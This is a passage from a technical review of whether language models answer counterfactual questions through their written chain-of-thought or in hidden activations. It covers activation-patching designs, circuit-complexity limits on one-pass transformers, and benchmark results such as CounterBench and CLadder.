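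The choice of run that supplies the activations can also affect the result. In the run where the program returned −7, r was 3, so the model may have stored a 3 at that position before writing it or separately from writing it. Moving those activations carries over any hidden value along with the written one. The text edit avoids this problem because the prompt still implies that r is 6.

Patching before the text starts raises a different difficulty. If the experimenter replaces the activations at the end of the question with those from the −7 run, the model may go on to write "r = 3" and answer 23. The replacement could have changed the answer through the text or independently of it. To distinguish these possibilities, the experimenter can make the same replacement but keep the original written reasoning fixed up to the words "the output is", so that the text supports 120 while the replaced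 activations support 23.

### What the results would have to look like

The table gives the result that each of the four possibilities from the previous section predicts for the hidden-number question.

| Test | The text computes the answer | The text only reports it | Both routes | Only the extra positions help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | Wrong if the model needs the text, otherwise 120 | 120 | Often 120 | Wrong |
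| Filler of equal length | Same as the direct answer | 120 | Often 120 | 120 |
| Cut before "r = 6" | Same as the direct answer | 120 | Often 120 | Wrong, unless filler replaces the missing text |
| "r = 6" edited to "r = 3" | 23 | 120 | 23 on some questions, 120 on others | 120 |
| Probe at the end of the question | 120 usually not readable | 120 readable | 120 readable, perhaps weakly | 120 not readable until later positions |
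| Activations for 3 patched in at the written 6 | 23 | 120 | 23 on some questions, 120 on others | 120, unless a hidden value of r sits at that position |

No test in the table is enough on its own. Editing the written steps comes closest, but the anachronism results show its limitation, which is that a model that had only been reporting its answer may still follow a wrong step that someone inserts.

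A convincing case that the text computed the answer, and that the model needed it, would combine three results. First, the model fails both when it must answer immediately and when filler of equal length replaces the reasoning, but it immediately answers 120 if the question states r. Second, it answers 23 after the edit. Third, when the original reasoning is kept, replacing the activations at the end of the question leaves the answer at 120.

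A convincing case that the text only reported the answer would need the opposite results. The model would answer 120 immediately, and it would still answer 120 after the edit, without working out r again. Replacing the activations at the end of the question would change the answer to 23, even though the text still said "r = 6".

Replacing activations while keeping the written text fixed is the most informative test because the two sources then support different answers. An answer of 23 is positive evidence of a hidden route. An answer of 120 is weaker evidence against one, since the model may have stored the value at a position the experimenter didn't change. This evidence is stronger if the same replacement produces 23 when the model writes its own reasoning, because the replaced activations evidently held the value of r. If the answer follows the text on some questions and the activations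 on others, the model probably uses both routes, and it is useful to measure how often each one determines the answer.

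## Can a transformer answer a counterfactual question in one pass?

A transformer can answer a counterfactual question in one forward pass only if the steps that must happen in sequence fit into its layers. Each layer can do many calculations at once, but the number of layers is fixed, and theorists have worked out much of what this makes impossible. Questions as small as the one about y = 2x + u are well within the limit, and researchers have trained small transformers to answer questions of that form without writing any steps.

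### What a fixed number of layers rules out

Theorists treat a transformer as a circuit, a network of logic gates that signals pass through once. A longer prompt makes the circuit wider, because there are more positions to compute at, but doesn't change its depth, the length of the longest path through it. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) builds on an earlier proof that a transformer answering without written reasoning can solve only problems in a class called TC0. A problem is in TC0 if circuits of some fixed depth can solve it at every input length, with a number of gates that grows no faster than a fixed power of that length. The gates include one that outputs 1 when most of its inputs are 1, which lets a circuit count in a single step. Adding up a long list of whole numbers and multiplying two long numbers are both in TC0. Tracking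 the state of a machine that changes state with every input symbol is probably not in TC0 for at least some machines.

How much written steps help depends on how their number grows with the input:

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What a transformer can solve | Example |
|---|---|---|
| None | At most the problems in TC0 | Adding up a list of numbers |
| About log n | At most what a computer can solve with about log n bits of working memory | None known where the steps help |
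| In proportion to n | At least everything that a machine with a fixed number of states can solve by reading the input once | Tracking five cups through a series of shuffles |
| A power of n | Exactly the problems that a computer can solve in a time that is a power of n (the class P) | Solving a system of linear equations |

A very short chain adds little because a circuit can try every version of it (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024, *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*). Ten binary tokens can form only 1,024 different chains, so a wide circuit can check all of them at once and keep the one the model would have written.

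Li and colleagues also prove a stricter limit for transformers that round every intermediate result to a fixed number of bits. Such a transformer can't compute in one pass whether a long enough string contains an odd or an even number of 1s. With T written steps, however, it can compute any circuit of T gates. In their construction, the model writes the output of one gate per token, so it uses a separate forward pass for each gate.

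Written steps might also help just because they give a network more to learn from. To test this, Li and colleagues trained some networks to predict the intermediate results at each input position, without feeding those results back in. Networks that wrote the steps could compose shuffles of five items, while those that didn't mostly stayed at about 20% accuracy, which is no better than guessing.

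Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) prove a similar result for systems of linear equations in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, using arithmetic that wraps round at a prime number. No transformer of fixed depth can solve all such systems directly, even if its width grows as a power of the number of equations. But a transformer with four layers and five attention heads per layer can write out the solution line by line, however many equations there are. Abduction can involve a similar system of equations when several hidden terms jointly affect several observed quantities.

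The proofs of limits on direct answers assume that the numbers inside the network have few bits, and most also assume unproved conjectures about circuits, such as the conjecture that TC0 is smaller than the classes thought to lie above it. According to *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), Chen and colleagues proved in 2024 the first limit for multi-layer models that needs no such conjecture. The positive results show that suitable weights exist, but not that training will find them. Merrill and Sabharwal also assume an idealised form of attention that weights its chosen positions equally, a rule that stops a position attending to itself, and a slightly altered normalisation step.

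The limits on direct answers are also worst-case results. They imply that any given transformer will fail on some long enough input, but they don't give the length, and the same transformer may answer almost every other input correctly. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) therefore studies average accuracy. Its main task is to combine a sequence of operations that can be pictured as turning an object with 60 possible orientations. According to the paper, the accuracy of any one-pass model on this task falls to chance once the sequence is long enough.

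He and colleagues trained small transformers from scratch on this task. Networks that wrote down the running result after each operation were right at every length up to 128. When the researchers replaced those written steps with filler, random tokens or a template, accuracy dropped to between 1.5% and 1.9%, about the 1.7% expected from guessing. Networks that had to answer without steps could follow about 8 operations with two layers, 30 with four, and 110 with eight, so the limit grew faster than the number of layers.

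Training can also fail to teach a network something its layers could compute. For a different set of 60 operations, a fixed-depth circuit could in principle get every answer right, but the networks that He and colleagues trained to answer in one pass got only a quarter right on sequences of length 128.

### One hidden term, a long chain, and many hidden terms

The question about y = 2x + u takes a small, fixed number of additions and multiplications, and the theory doesn't rule out a transformer doing them in one pass. The program with a hidden number r from 2 to 8 is also small enough. A wide layer could compute, for all seven values of r in parallel, what the program would return for the observed input and for the altered one. Only r = 6 gives the observed −4, so the network would keep that value's result for the altered input, 120.

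A long causal chain looks harder to handle in one pass. Suppose each variable takes one of a few values and depends on the variable before it and on its own hidden term. If the question gives all the actual values, and each neighbouring pair determines the later variable's hidden term, a transformer can do the abduction in parallel by inferring all the hidden terms at once. Prediction seems to need sequential steps, because a change to the first variable has to pass through all the others.

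But a network can shorten that sequence by combining links. Once the hidden terms are fixed, each link is a small lookup table from the value of one variable to the value of the next. Two neighbouring tables combine into one that skips the variable between them, so eight links become four, then two, then one, in three rounds. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2022) proves that a transformer can follow any finite-state process for T steps in this way with log₂ T layers, rounded up. A thousand links take 10 layers and a million take 20. With 60 possible values per variable, the construction uses vectors of 122 numbers and feed-forward parts with 3,660 units. These sizes are modest for a language model, although the feed-forward parts have one more layer than usual.

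The rotation task that He and colleagues used has the same structure as prediction along a chain of 60-valued variables. With two, four and eight layers, the pairwise method would cover 4, 16 and 256 steps, while their trained networks covered about 8, 30 and 110. The networks evidently learned to handle several steps per layer, but with eight layers they covered fewer than half as many steps as the known pairwise method would.

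Abduction gets hard when the observation depends on many hidden variables jointly. For example, a program might have 50 hidden switches. On input 0, it prints 1 if the switches satisfy every condition in a long list, such as "switch 3 is on or switch 17 is off", and prints 0 otherwise. On input 1, it prints 1 if the first switch is on. We saw it print 1 on input 0, and we want to know whether it could have printed 1 if the input had been 1.

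To answer, we have to find out whether any of the roughly 560 trillion settings with the first switch on satisfies the whole list. This is the satisfiability problem. Nobody knows a method that solves it quickly in every case, and most computer scientists think none exists. If they are right, written steps don't solve the problem either, because a chain whose length is a power of the input length can solve only problems in the class P. If the question stated how the switches were set, the model would only have to look at the first one.

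*On the Complexity of Counterfactual Reasoning* (Han, Chen and Darwiche, 2022) can seem to contradict this, because it proves that counterfactual questions about a fully specified causal model are not much harder than interventional ones. One of its examples is a half adder, a circuit with one gate for the sum digit of two binary inputs and another for the carry. The inputs are 1 and 0, and both outputs are 0, although the sum digit should be 1. The counterfactual question is whether the circuit would have behaved correctly if both inputs had been 1.

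The sum gate must be faulty, and the carry gate may be too. If a faulty gate always outputs 0, the sum digit would have been 0, which happens to be right for 1 + 1, so the answer depends on how likely the carry gate is to work.

Han and colleagues compute such answers with a twin network. It contains two copies of every variable except the hidden ones, which both copies share. The observations go into one copy and the altered inputs into the other, and an algorithm then calculates the probability of the answer in the second copy. The time this takes depends on treewidth, a measure of how densely the variables connect, which stays low for a chain of any length. For n variables and treewidth w, standard algorithms take about n·exp(w) time. Han and colleagues prove that the twin network's treewidth is at most 2w + 1, so answering a counterfactual takes roughly the square of the original time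 at worst. In their tests on random networks of 50 to 300 variables, the widths less than doubled, and often increased much less.

The contradiction is only apparent, because "interventional" covers two kinds of question. In Han and colleagues' version, the hidden terms are unknown, and the algorithm has to average over their possible values. Vashishtha and colleagues, whose caterer and program questions come from the same theory, state the hidden value. Inferring hidden terms takes at most about the square of the computation needed to average over them, but it can therefore take enormously more than using values that are given. The treewidth bound also measures total computation, so it doesn't determine how many layers a transformer would need.

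### Small transformers trained on counterfactual questions

Miller, Schölkopf and Guo (2025), in *Counterfactual reasoning*, trained small networks on nothing but counterfactual questions. This is direct evidence, and in their main experiment the transformer has to give its answer immediately. The causal model is

y = βx + u

which is the earlier example with an unknown slope β instead of 2. Each prompt gives between 1 and 50 pairs of x and y, all with the same β but each with its own u. It then points to one pair and supplies a new value, x′. The network has to predict what y would have been for that pair if x had been x′. If the pairs were (1, 3), (2, 3) and (3, 7), with a true slope of 2, the hidden terms would be 1, −1 and 1. For the third pair and x′ = 5, the right answer would be 11.

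The network therefore has to estimate the slope from all the pairs and also use the pair the question is about. To make each prompt, Miller and colleagues drew a number θ between −6 and 6, then drew the slope, the x values and the hidden terms from bell curves centred on θ with variance 1. They trained the network on 200,000 batches of 64 prompts to minimise the average squared difference between the predicted and true y′ (the mean squared error).

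Their transformer has the same design as GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, with 12 layers of 8 attention heads each in this version. Its inputs were numbers supplied directly as vectors, with no text. They also trained three recurrent networks, which read a prompt item by item and update a running memory. Recurrent networks take more sequential steps on longer prompts, so their success doesn't show what a fixed number of layers can do.

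All four networks learned the task, and the transformer needed the fewest example pairs to reach a low error. Miller and colleagues describe its error as near optimal when the prompt contains enough pairs. With more than 17 pairs, the simplest recurrent network did significantly worse than the other three, which didn't differ significantly from one another.

A network could do fairly well while ignoring the pair that the question points to. It could estimate β and the average hidden term from all the pairs and answer with βx′ plus that average. Its mean squared error would be about 1, the variance of the hidden terms, compared with a variance of 169 for the answers. Only an error below 1 shows that the network used the pair in question. With dozens of pairs, a near-optimal error would be well below 1, so the main experiment passes this test if its error is in fact near-optimal.

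The results for other equations are less convincing. Miller and colleagues trained transformers with 8 layers and one head per layer on three more equations, and compared their error with the variance of the answers. The last column below, calculated from the distributions they used, gives the error of a network that used the exact values of β and the average hidden term but did not use the u of the pair in question.

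| Rule for y | Variance of the answers | Transformer's error | Error if it ignored the pair's own u |
|---|---|---|---|
| tanh of (βx + u)/13 | 0.3144 | 0.0058 | At most 0.0059 |
| Sigmoid of (βx + u)/13 | 0.0355 | 0.0005 | At most 0.0004 |
| βxu, rescaled | 0.7888 | 0.0437 | About 0.046 |

(Tanh and the sigmoid are S-shaped functions that squeeze any number into a fixed range.) The transformers' errors are 18 to 71 times smaller than the variances, but a network could achieve about the same errors without any abduction. A network that did use u but estimated β imperfectly might also have the same errors. So we can't tell from these three results whether the transformers inferred anything from the particular pair.

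Miller and colleagues also removed parts of the transformer to test which ones the task requires. Without attention, its error stayed as high as if it had given the same answer to every question. This was inevitable, because the final position then has access to x′ but none of the pairs. Networks with attention but no feed-forward layers learned from the pairs, although the smaller ones had a higher error than the full model.

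The error also fell as eight attention heads were spread across more layers (one, two, four or eight). The one-layer network did not do significantly better with 50 pairs than with one. Deeper networks also have more feed-forward parts, but the trend was the same in networks without any, so those parts can't be the whole explanation. It makes sense that several layers would help, because the network has to connect each x with its own y before it can estimate a slope, and it needs the slope before it can adjust the right pair.

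The third factor was the variety of the training data, which Miller and colleagues measured by the effective number of different values of θ. Error fell as this number rose, and they conclude that about ten were needed. The result also held when the training values of θ came from a uniform distribution and the test values from a bell curve, or the reverse. This was a mild change because the two distributions had the same mean and variance.

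A further experiment used simulated populations of predators and prey. The network had to produce an entire alternative history one value at a time, with its earlier predictions as input, so the experiment isn't evidence about one-pass answers.

### How the hidden term drops out

These networks may never have computed u at all. Miller and colleagues prove a lemma (their Lemma 1) that explains why. Suppose that y = T(f(x), u), where f is some function of x and T combines the result with the hidden term. Suppose also that, for any fixed f(x), different values of u always give different values of y. The observation then determines u, which we can write as u = T⁻¹(f(x), y). Putting this into the equation for the altered case gives

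y′ = T(f(x′), T⁻¹(f(x), y))

The right-hand side contains only f(x), f(x′) and y, so a network can learn it as a single function of things that it can get from the prompt. In the linear case, u = y − βx, and therefore

y′ = βx′ + y − βx = y + β(x′ − x)

For y = 2x + u, with x = 3, y = 7 and x′ = 5, this gives 7 + 2·(5 − 3) = 11. Pearl's three steps give the same answer, but they first use abduction to find u = 1, which this calculation skips.

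A correct answer therefore doesn't show that the network ever represented u, and a wrong answer doesn't show whether it did either. Suppose a network estimates the slope as 2.1 instead of 2. If it follows the three steps, it gets u = 7 − 6.3 = 0.7 and then y′ = 10.5 + 0.7 = 11.2. The shortcut gives 7 + 2.1·2, which is also 11.2. The two methods can't be distinguished on this task from answers alone. Researchers would have to change the network's activations and see how the answer changes.

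The transformer's error relative to the variance was largest for the rule y = βxu. This looks like the easiest of the three extra rules, because the answer, y′ = (x′/x)·y, doesn't even depend on the slope β. The transformer may not have learned the formula, or it may have divided inaccurately when x was close to zero.

The shortcut can even make a counterfactual question easier than the interventional version. In a chain of on-off variables, suppose each variable either copies the one before it or reverses it, depending on a hidden term. If the first variable was off and the last was on, then turning the first on would have turned the last off, however long the chain is. In the interventional version, the model is given all the hidden terms and has to work out the last variable, which requires determining whether the number of reversals is odd or even. Li and colleagues prove that a transformer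 with fixed precision can't do this in one pass at every length.

Vashishtha and colleagues tested models on programs that don't allow such an easy shortcut, and the models did worse on counterfactual questions than on interventional ones. In the program with the hidden number r, the altered output depends on whether r is below 5. A network could learn a rule that maps −4 directly to 120, but the rule would have to distinguish the same cases that r does. When the program returns only a remainder, several values of r can fit the observation, and the lemma doesn't apply.

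### From small networks to large language models

If the transformer's error in the linear task is as low as Miller and colleagues describe, their experiment shows that a transformer can answer a full counterfactual question without written reasoning. It shows this only for questions of the size tested. It does not show whether ChatGPT or Claude can also answer such questions in one pass, or whether they do so in the same way.

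Their network was trained on 12.8 million prompts of a single kind, all with the same layout and the relevant pair marked, and its only training signal was the correct counterfactual value. A language model has to infer from ordinary sentences which variable changed, which equation applies and what should stay fixed. It may also have learned facts that conflict with the premise. Researchers have studied this problem in small transformers trained on knowledge graphs, but it doesn't arise for a network trained only on numbers.

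He et al. put their rotation task into words and tested Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters on it. The prompt named the 60 orientations and listed what each rotation does to each of them. On problems with four rotations, the largest model was right 62% of the time with its full written reasoning, while no model was right more than 3% of the time with filler or no reasoning.

The number of layers can't explain this failure, since a two-layer network trained for the task can follow about eight rotations. The Qwen3 models did just as badly without written steps when the 60 operations amounted to adding numbers on a 60-hour clock, which a single pass can handle at any length. They more likely failed because they had never learned to look up and combine so many unfamiliar names at once. Training models to do this might change the result, and so might training them to reason in their hidden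 activations, but only for tasks that fit into the available layers.

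## How much does writing out steps raise accuracy on counterfactual questions?

Asking a model to write out its steps usually raises its score on counterfactual questions, but the effect in the studies below ranges from losses of more than 20 percentage points to a gain of 40. The large gains come from questions that don't require the model to infer anything hidden. There is very little evidence on full counterfactuals, and the one comparison below that may include them shows a gain of about half a point.

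All of this evidence is direct, since the questions are counterfactual. But the studies mostly compare a prompt that requests steps with one that doesn't mention them, rather than one that forces the model to answer without them. A model may write steps without being asked, in which case the comparison understates the effect of writing them. The comparison can also overstate that effect, because a prompt that requests steps often adds instructions or solved examples.

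### Familiar tasks with changed rules

Wu and colleagues ran nearly all their changed-rule tasks twice on GPT-4 and three other models from early 2023, once with "Let's think step by step" in the prompt and once without. The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on the changed versions, in per cent, averaged where a task had several.

| Task | Questions | Without the sentence | With it |
|---|---|---|---|
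| Adding two-digit numbers in base 8 | 1,000 | 82.3 | 60.2 |
| The same in base 9 | 1,000 | 23.4 | 38.6 |
| The same in base 11 | 1,000 | 38.4 | 56.5 |
| The same in base 16 | 1,000 | 63.0 | 74.0 |
| Running Python code with lists numbered from 1 | 113 | 18.6 | 24.8 |
| Finding subject and verb in reordered English | 100 for each of 5 orders | 65.6 | 68.6 |
| Logic with premises that violate common sense | 81 | 74.1 | 82.7 |
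| Locating objects when compass directions have changed | 100 for each of 6 changes | 30.3 | 25.5 |
| Writing code to draw an object flipped or rotated | 100 for each of 3 changes | 56.3 | 50.0 |
| Guitar chords in altered tunings | 120 for each of 5 tunings | 12.3 | 17.3 |
| Ukulele chords in altered tunings | 108 for each of 4 tunings | 1.9 | 10.2 |
| Naming a note of a melody in another key | 1,120 | 20.4 | 44.9 |
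| Judging chess openings with knights and bishops swapped | 400 | 50.0 | 53.6 |
| Completing a set in the card game SET, with one rule inverted | 100 | 21.0 | 61.0 |

Guessing would get half of the chess questions right, about one in ten of the card questions, and almost none of the sums. On the chess openings, GPT-4 was at chance without the sentence asking it to write out steps and barely above chance with it, although it could always say where the knights and bishops started.

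Writing out steps raised accuracy most on the card game. Three cards normally form a set if, for each attribute (colour, shape, shading and number), they are all the same or all different. Wu and colleagues inverted the rule for number, so that exactly two of the three cards had to have the same number. GPT-4 was given a board of 12 cards and two of the cards in a set, and had to find the third. It makes sense that writing helped, since people would use paper to check four attributes for each candidate.

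The drop in accuracy in base 8 is harder to explain. GPT-4 must have got at least 22% of those sums right without the request for steps and wrong with it. Wu and colleagues suggest that asking for steps may lead a model to treat an easy task as a hard one. Alternatively, the model may have memorised some answers without learning how to derive them. The weaker models sometimes lost even more. In base 16, Claude 1.3 fell from 32.4% to 6.6%, and PaLM-2 from 23.4% to 1.2%.

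Written steps can produce higher accuracy than this loss suggests. When Wu and colleagues put one worked example in the prompt, GPT-4's step-by-step accuracy in base 8 rose from 60.2% to 97.3%. In base 9, it took 16 examples to raise accuracy from 38.6% to 88.4%. A low score with written steps may just mean that the model hasn't settled on a good method for writing them.

### Questions about a stated causal model

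Also in 2023, Jin and colleagues published CLadder, a set of formal yes-or-no questions about cause and effect, some of them counterfactual. They also proposed CausalCoT, a prompting method in which the model writes down the causal graph, the type of question, the given data and a formal version of the question, and then derives the answer.

Chen, Singh and colleagues (2025) later tested CausalCoT on CLadder's counterfactual questions in *CounterBench*, using two models from Google's Gemini 1.5 family. Accuracy was 64.20% with an ordinary prompt and 64.77% with CausalCoT, compared with about 50% for guessing. Those percentages would fit 113 and 114 right answers out of 176, so the gain may be a single question. Errors on CLadder are also hard to interpret. Vashishtha and colleagues point out that some of its questions require advanced tools of causal inference, so a wrong answer may come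 from misreading the graph, choosing the wrong formula or making an arithmetic mistake.

Chen and colleagues' benchmark, CounterBench, has 1,200 yes-or-no questions about chains of five to nine events with invented names such as "Ziklo". In a simple question, X causes V1, V1 causes V2, and so on up to Y, and the model must say whether Y would occur if X had not occurred. Harder versions change two events at once, add an observation, or give an event several causes. Half of the answers are "yes", so guessing scores 50%. Two doctoral students who specialise in causal inference averaged 97.75% on a sample of 200 questions, which took them four hours.

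The table shows the accuracy of all ten models under three prompts. The ordinary prompt contains no special instructions. CoIn is Chen and colleagues' own method.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | CausalCoT | CoIn |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (Babbage-002) | 49.6 | 9.8 | 45.8 |
| GPT-3 (Davinci-002) | 51.9 | 49.3 | 49.6 |
| GPT-3.5 | 50.6 | 49.1 | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.4 | 59.8 | 79.9 |
| GPT-4o | 52.8 | 75.8 | 89.4 |
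| Claude 3 Sonnet | 51.6 | 59.0 | 89.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 39.8 | 64.2 | 79.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B | 50.4 | 64.8 | 83.9 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 68.0 | 71.0 | 89.9 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 51.9 | 74.2 | 91.8 |

CausalCoT improved seven of the ten models Chen and colleagues tested, and GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek-V3 each gained more than 20 points. The three that didn't improve were the oldest. One of them, Babbage, scored 9.8%, mostly because it failed to answer "yes" or "no" at all. These figures don't really support Chen and colleagues' statement that CausalCoT brought most models little or no improvement. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) summarises CounterBench as showing near-random performance, which is fair for the ordinary prompt but leaves out how much most models gained from CausalCoT.

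CoIn is a prompt that has the model carry out the whole procedure in text, though it is often described as a search. The prompt includes worked examples and adds two stages to Pearl's three steps. The model first lists the causal links and the values stated in the question, then performs abduction and intervention. To predict the outcome, it repeatedly picks an event whose causes are all known and works out whether it happens, until the outcome is settled. Finally, it checks every value against its rule.

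The last two stages seem to address the main source of error. When Chen and colleagues sorted the errors that models made with CausalCoT, 86% occurred in working out the consequences, after the model had correctly written down the causal links. CausalCoT and CoIn both produce a lot of text, so writing alone can't explain the difference between them. GPT-4o's 13.6-point gain came from a better procedure, the worked examples, or both.

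Chen and colleagues also tried a method that combines a chain of thought with external causal inference software. All ten models scored between 47% and 53% with it. The researchers had to rebuild the method from a published description, so flaws in their version may partly explain these scores, but the result is another sign that reasoning in text isn't enough to get these questions right.

Under the ordinary prompt, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash-8B gave the same answer to every question in four of the five categories, which guarantees a score of exactly 50%. We can learn almost nothing from those scores about what the models could work out silently. The number of layers is unlikely to be the obstacle, because a chain of nine events has eight links, and the pairwise method from the previous section covers eight links in three layers.

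### Newer models

*On the Eligibility of LLMs for Counterfactual Reasoning* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested more recent models, including GPT-5, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on separate stages of answering a counterfactual question. In one example, a student from a low-income family had no tutoring, studied five hours a week and scored 78 in an exam. With tutoring, she would have studied nine hours and scored 85.

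A model has to identify the variables in such a case, including study time, a mediator (something through which the cause affects the outcome). It then has to draw the causal graph, identify what the question changes, and work out the new study time and the new score. Yang and colleagues gave the model the correct results of the earlier stages at each stage, so that one mistake wouldn't affect later answers.

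The questions came from 11 existing datasets of 274 to 17,410 items. Most scores are F1 scores, which combine the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of the right answers it found. The paper reports no chance level for them. The models were good at drawing graphs, mostly scoring above 90, and at spotting the change. They did worse at working out the final outcome, where GPT-5 scored between 69 and 88 depending on the dataset, and Llama 4 Scout, a smaller open model, scored between 39 and 64.

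Yang and colleagues then tried three ways of eliciting written reasoning. One was a plain chain-of-thought. In self-consistency, the model writes several chains, here five, and the most common answer wins. In tree-of-thought, the model explores several branches, and a scoring rule compares the intermediate results. They tested these on four models and six datasets, and only at the stages where the model has to infer something the question leaves unstated. These are the average gains in F1 points over the 24 combinations:

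| Method | Actual mediator | Counterfactual mediator | Counterfactual outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 6.2 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| Self-consistency | 7.3 | 5.8 | 4.3 |
| Tree-of-thought | 7.3 | 5.2 | 3.7 |

On CRASS, a set of everyday what-if questions, plain chain-of-thought raised o4-mini's outcome score from 86.2 to 89.3 and Llama 4 Scout's from 63.5 to 67.7. On a set of programming problems, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 47.3 to 49.4. These gains are small compared with the 23 points GPT-4o gained on CounterBench.

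I doubt that the gains show newer models can do without written reasoning, because they don't measure the difference between writing out steps and not writing them. Three of the four models in this comparison are trained to reason in text before they answer, so their baseline probably already includes a long chain. The answer format that Yang and colleagues print also has a line for the counterfactual mediator just above the line for the outcome. If they used that format for the baseline, even Llama 4 Scout wrote down an intermediate step before its answer. However, their settings list a line break as a stop signal, which would cut most reasoning short if they applied it literally.

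The scoring also adds some noise. In one example, a runner collapses during a marathon, and the expected mediator is dehydration. Tree-of-thought led models to name overexertion or lack of training, which counted as wrong. Yang and colleagues call this overthinking, but a reader could reasonably defend overexertion as an answer.

A side experiment by Yang and colleagues suggests that writing out steps might matter more when the answer depends on information from further back. They asked models for a mediator that depended on information one, two or three steps back. On code problems, o4-mini's score dropped from 72.2 at one step to 63.5 at two and 9.7 at three. A written record of the intermediate values ought to help, but they report no comparison with and without one.

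The same study includes sums in unusual number bases, the task on which GPT-4 had uneven results in 2023. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 82.7 and Llama 4 Scout had 52.4. These scores aren't directly comparable with Wu and colleagues' accuracies. Yang and colleagues didn't test the effect of extra written steps on these sums.

*The Illusion of What If* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) examines the quality of written reasoning on 220 open-ended what-if questions from science, the humanities and social science. Because these questions have no single right answer, the study turns each response into a graph of events and mechanisms and checks whether the graph is coherent. It finds missing causal links, drift from the premise and disconnected fragments in responses that read fluently, which suggests that a model can write many plausible steps without connecting them into a working chain.

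### When the hidden value is withheld

Vashishtha and colleagues provide the cleanest test of abduction, using paired questions that either give or withhold a hidden value. They report that o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 did 25–40% worse when the value was withheld. All eight models they list also did worse on word problems that withheld it, such as the one about the caterer's undisclosed fee. GPT-4o fell from 93.1% to 68.6%, Llama 3.3 70B from 95.1% to 82.2%, and Qwen2.5 72B from 79.7% to 73.1%.

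The study didn't test models answering directly, so it doesn't measure how much writing out steps helps. The printed prompts for the programs ask for step-by-step reasoning, and models could use up to 16,000 tokens. But room to write wasn't enough to make the models reliable. With the same token limit, the reasoning models ran the programs nearly perfectly when they knew the hidden value but often failed when they had to find it.

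One of the printed programs shows what that involves. It runs a loop x times, counting from 0. On each pass it adds r plus the count to a first total and twice the count to a second total, then subtracts 5 from the first total if it is larger than the second. At the end it adds the totals, divides by 5 and drops the remainder. An input of 10 gave 36, and the counterfactual question is what an input of 8 would have given.

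If r is known to be 9, a model runs the loop eight times and gets 23. If r is withheld, there is no simple formula for finding it, because the number of times the program subtracts 5 depends on r. The natural method is to try values, running the loop ten times for each: 8 gives 35, 9 gives 36 and 10 gives 37. On programs with such loops, models not trained for long reasoning mostly scored below 10% when r was withheld, but could exceed 70% when it was revealed.

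Withholding r therefore also makes the question longer and can make several answers possible. The table shows how often the models listed exactly the right outputs when r was withheld, and their F1 scores, which give credit for a partial list.

| Programs | Questions | o4-mini, partial credit | o4-mini, exact | Claude Sonnet 4, partial credit | Claude Sonnet 4, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short if-else | 500 | 91.1 | 76.2 | 79.1 | 60.6 |
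| Longer if-else | 480 | 95.9 | 90.2 | 81.3 | 59.0 |
| Three hidden numbers | 575 | 51.9 | 42.3 | 63.5 | 58.8 |
| While-loops | 480 | 84.6 | 74.4 | 53.0 | 46.9 |

On the short programs, o4-mini scores 15 points lower on exact match than on partial credit. The gap evidently comes from answers in which it found some of the right outputs but missed others or added wrong ones. Such incomplete abduction is a milder failure than not attempting abduction. Vashishtha and colleagues write that reasoning models achieve "less than half" on these questions, but o4-mini falls below half only on the programs with three hidden numbers.

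They also base their case for blaming abduction on an analysis of the written reasoning. They describe models that try every possible hidden value, models that assume one (say, r = 3) because the problem looks too complex, and models that get lost in needless case distinctions. They had o4-mini grade the reasoning of Qwen models from 1 to 5 on planning and on execution. Larger models made fewer execution errors but didn't plan better.

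However, the grading instructions give top marks for setting up an equation and lower marks for starting by trying out values, even though trying values is a good way to do abduction for the loop program above. The analysis also covers only Qwen models, so the diagnosis for o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 rests on the gap between the paired questions.

It isn't clear that longer reasoning closes this gap either. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, which is trained to reason at length, got 63.1% of the loop programs exactly right, while Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, an ordinary model of the same size, got 6.2%. But on the word problems with a hidden value, the reasoning model scored 60.7% and the ordinary model scored 73.1%. The models differ in training as well as in how much they write, so neither result isolates the effect of writing more.

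### Which benchmarks require abduction?

Vashishtha and colleagues object to many other benchmarks described as "counterfactual" for the same reason they object to base-9 addition. They accept that many of these were built to study robustness or bias, not counterfactuals in Pearl's sense. But the objection matters here because it applies to the benchmarks where writing out steps raises accuracy most.

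Three of the datasets in Yang and colleagues' study change only a stated rule, as Wu and colleagues' tasks do: the sums in other bases, the English sentences with a different word order, and the programs to be run under a changed convention.

The questions in CRASS and the open-ended questions from Wang and colleagues are closer to the Eiffel Tower question, since they combine a false premise with general knowledge. For example, you don't need to infer a hidden value to know that if a woman hadn't opened a treasure chest, it would have stayed closed.

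CounterBench is harder to classify. Chen and colleagues define its questions with structural causal models, and CoIn includes an abduction stage, but Vashishtha and colleagues group CounterBench with the benchmarks that give full information. As far as I can see, the published question templates support that grouping, because a model can answer them by setting X to "did not happen" and following the causal links forward. Most of CounterBench is therefore interventional by the definitions used here.

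For the paired problems with a withheld value, there is no comparison with and without written steps. On CLadder's counterfactual questions, CausalCoT added 0.57 points for two models that are now old. From this evidence, we can say little about how much writing out steps helps with abduction.

### Why a higher score fits several explanations

GPT-4o's rise from 52.8% to 75.8% on CounterBench is compatible with all four of the ways in which a model might produce its answer.

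Writing out the steps may itself have raised accuracy, since GPT-4o writes down whether each event happens and reads that back before going on to the next one. The further rise to 89.4% with CoIn fits this explanation well, because CoIn makes the model work through the events in this way and then check what it wrote.

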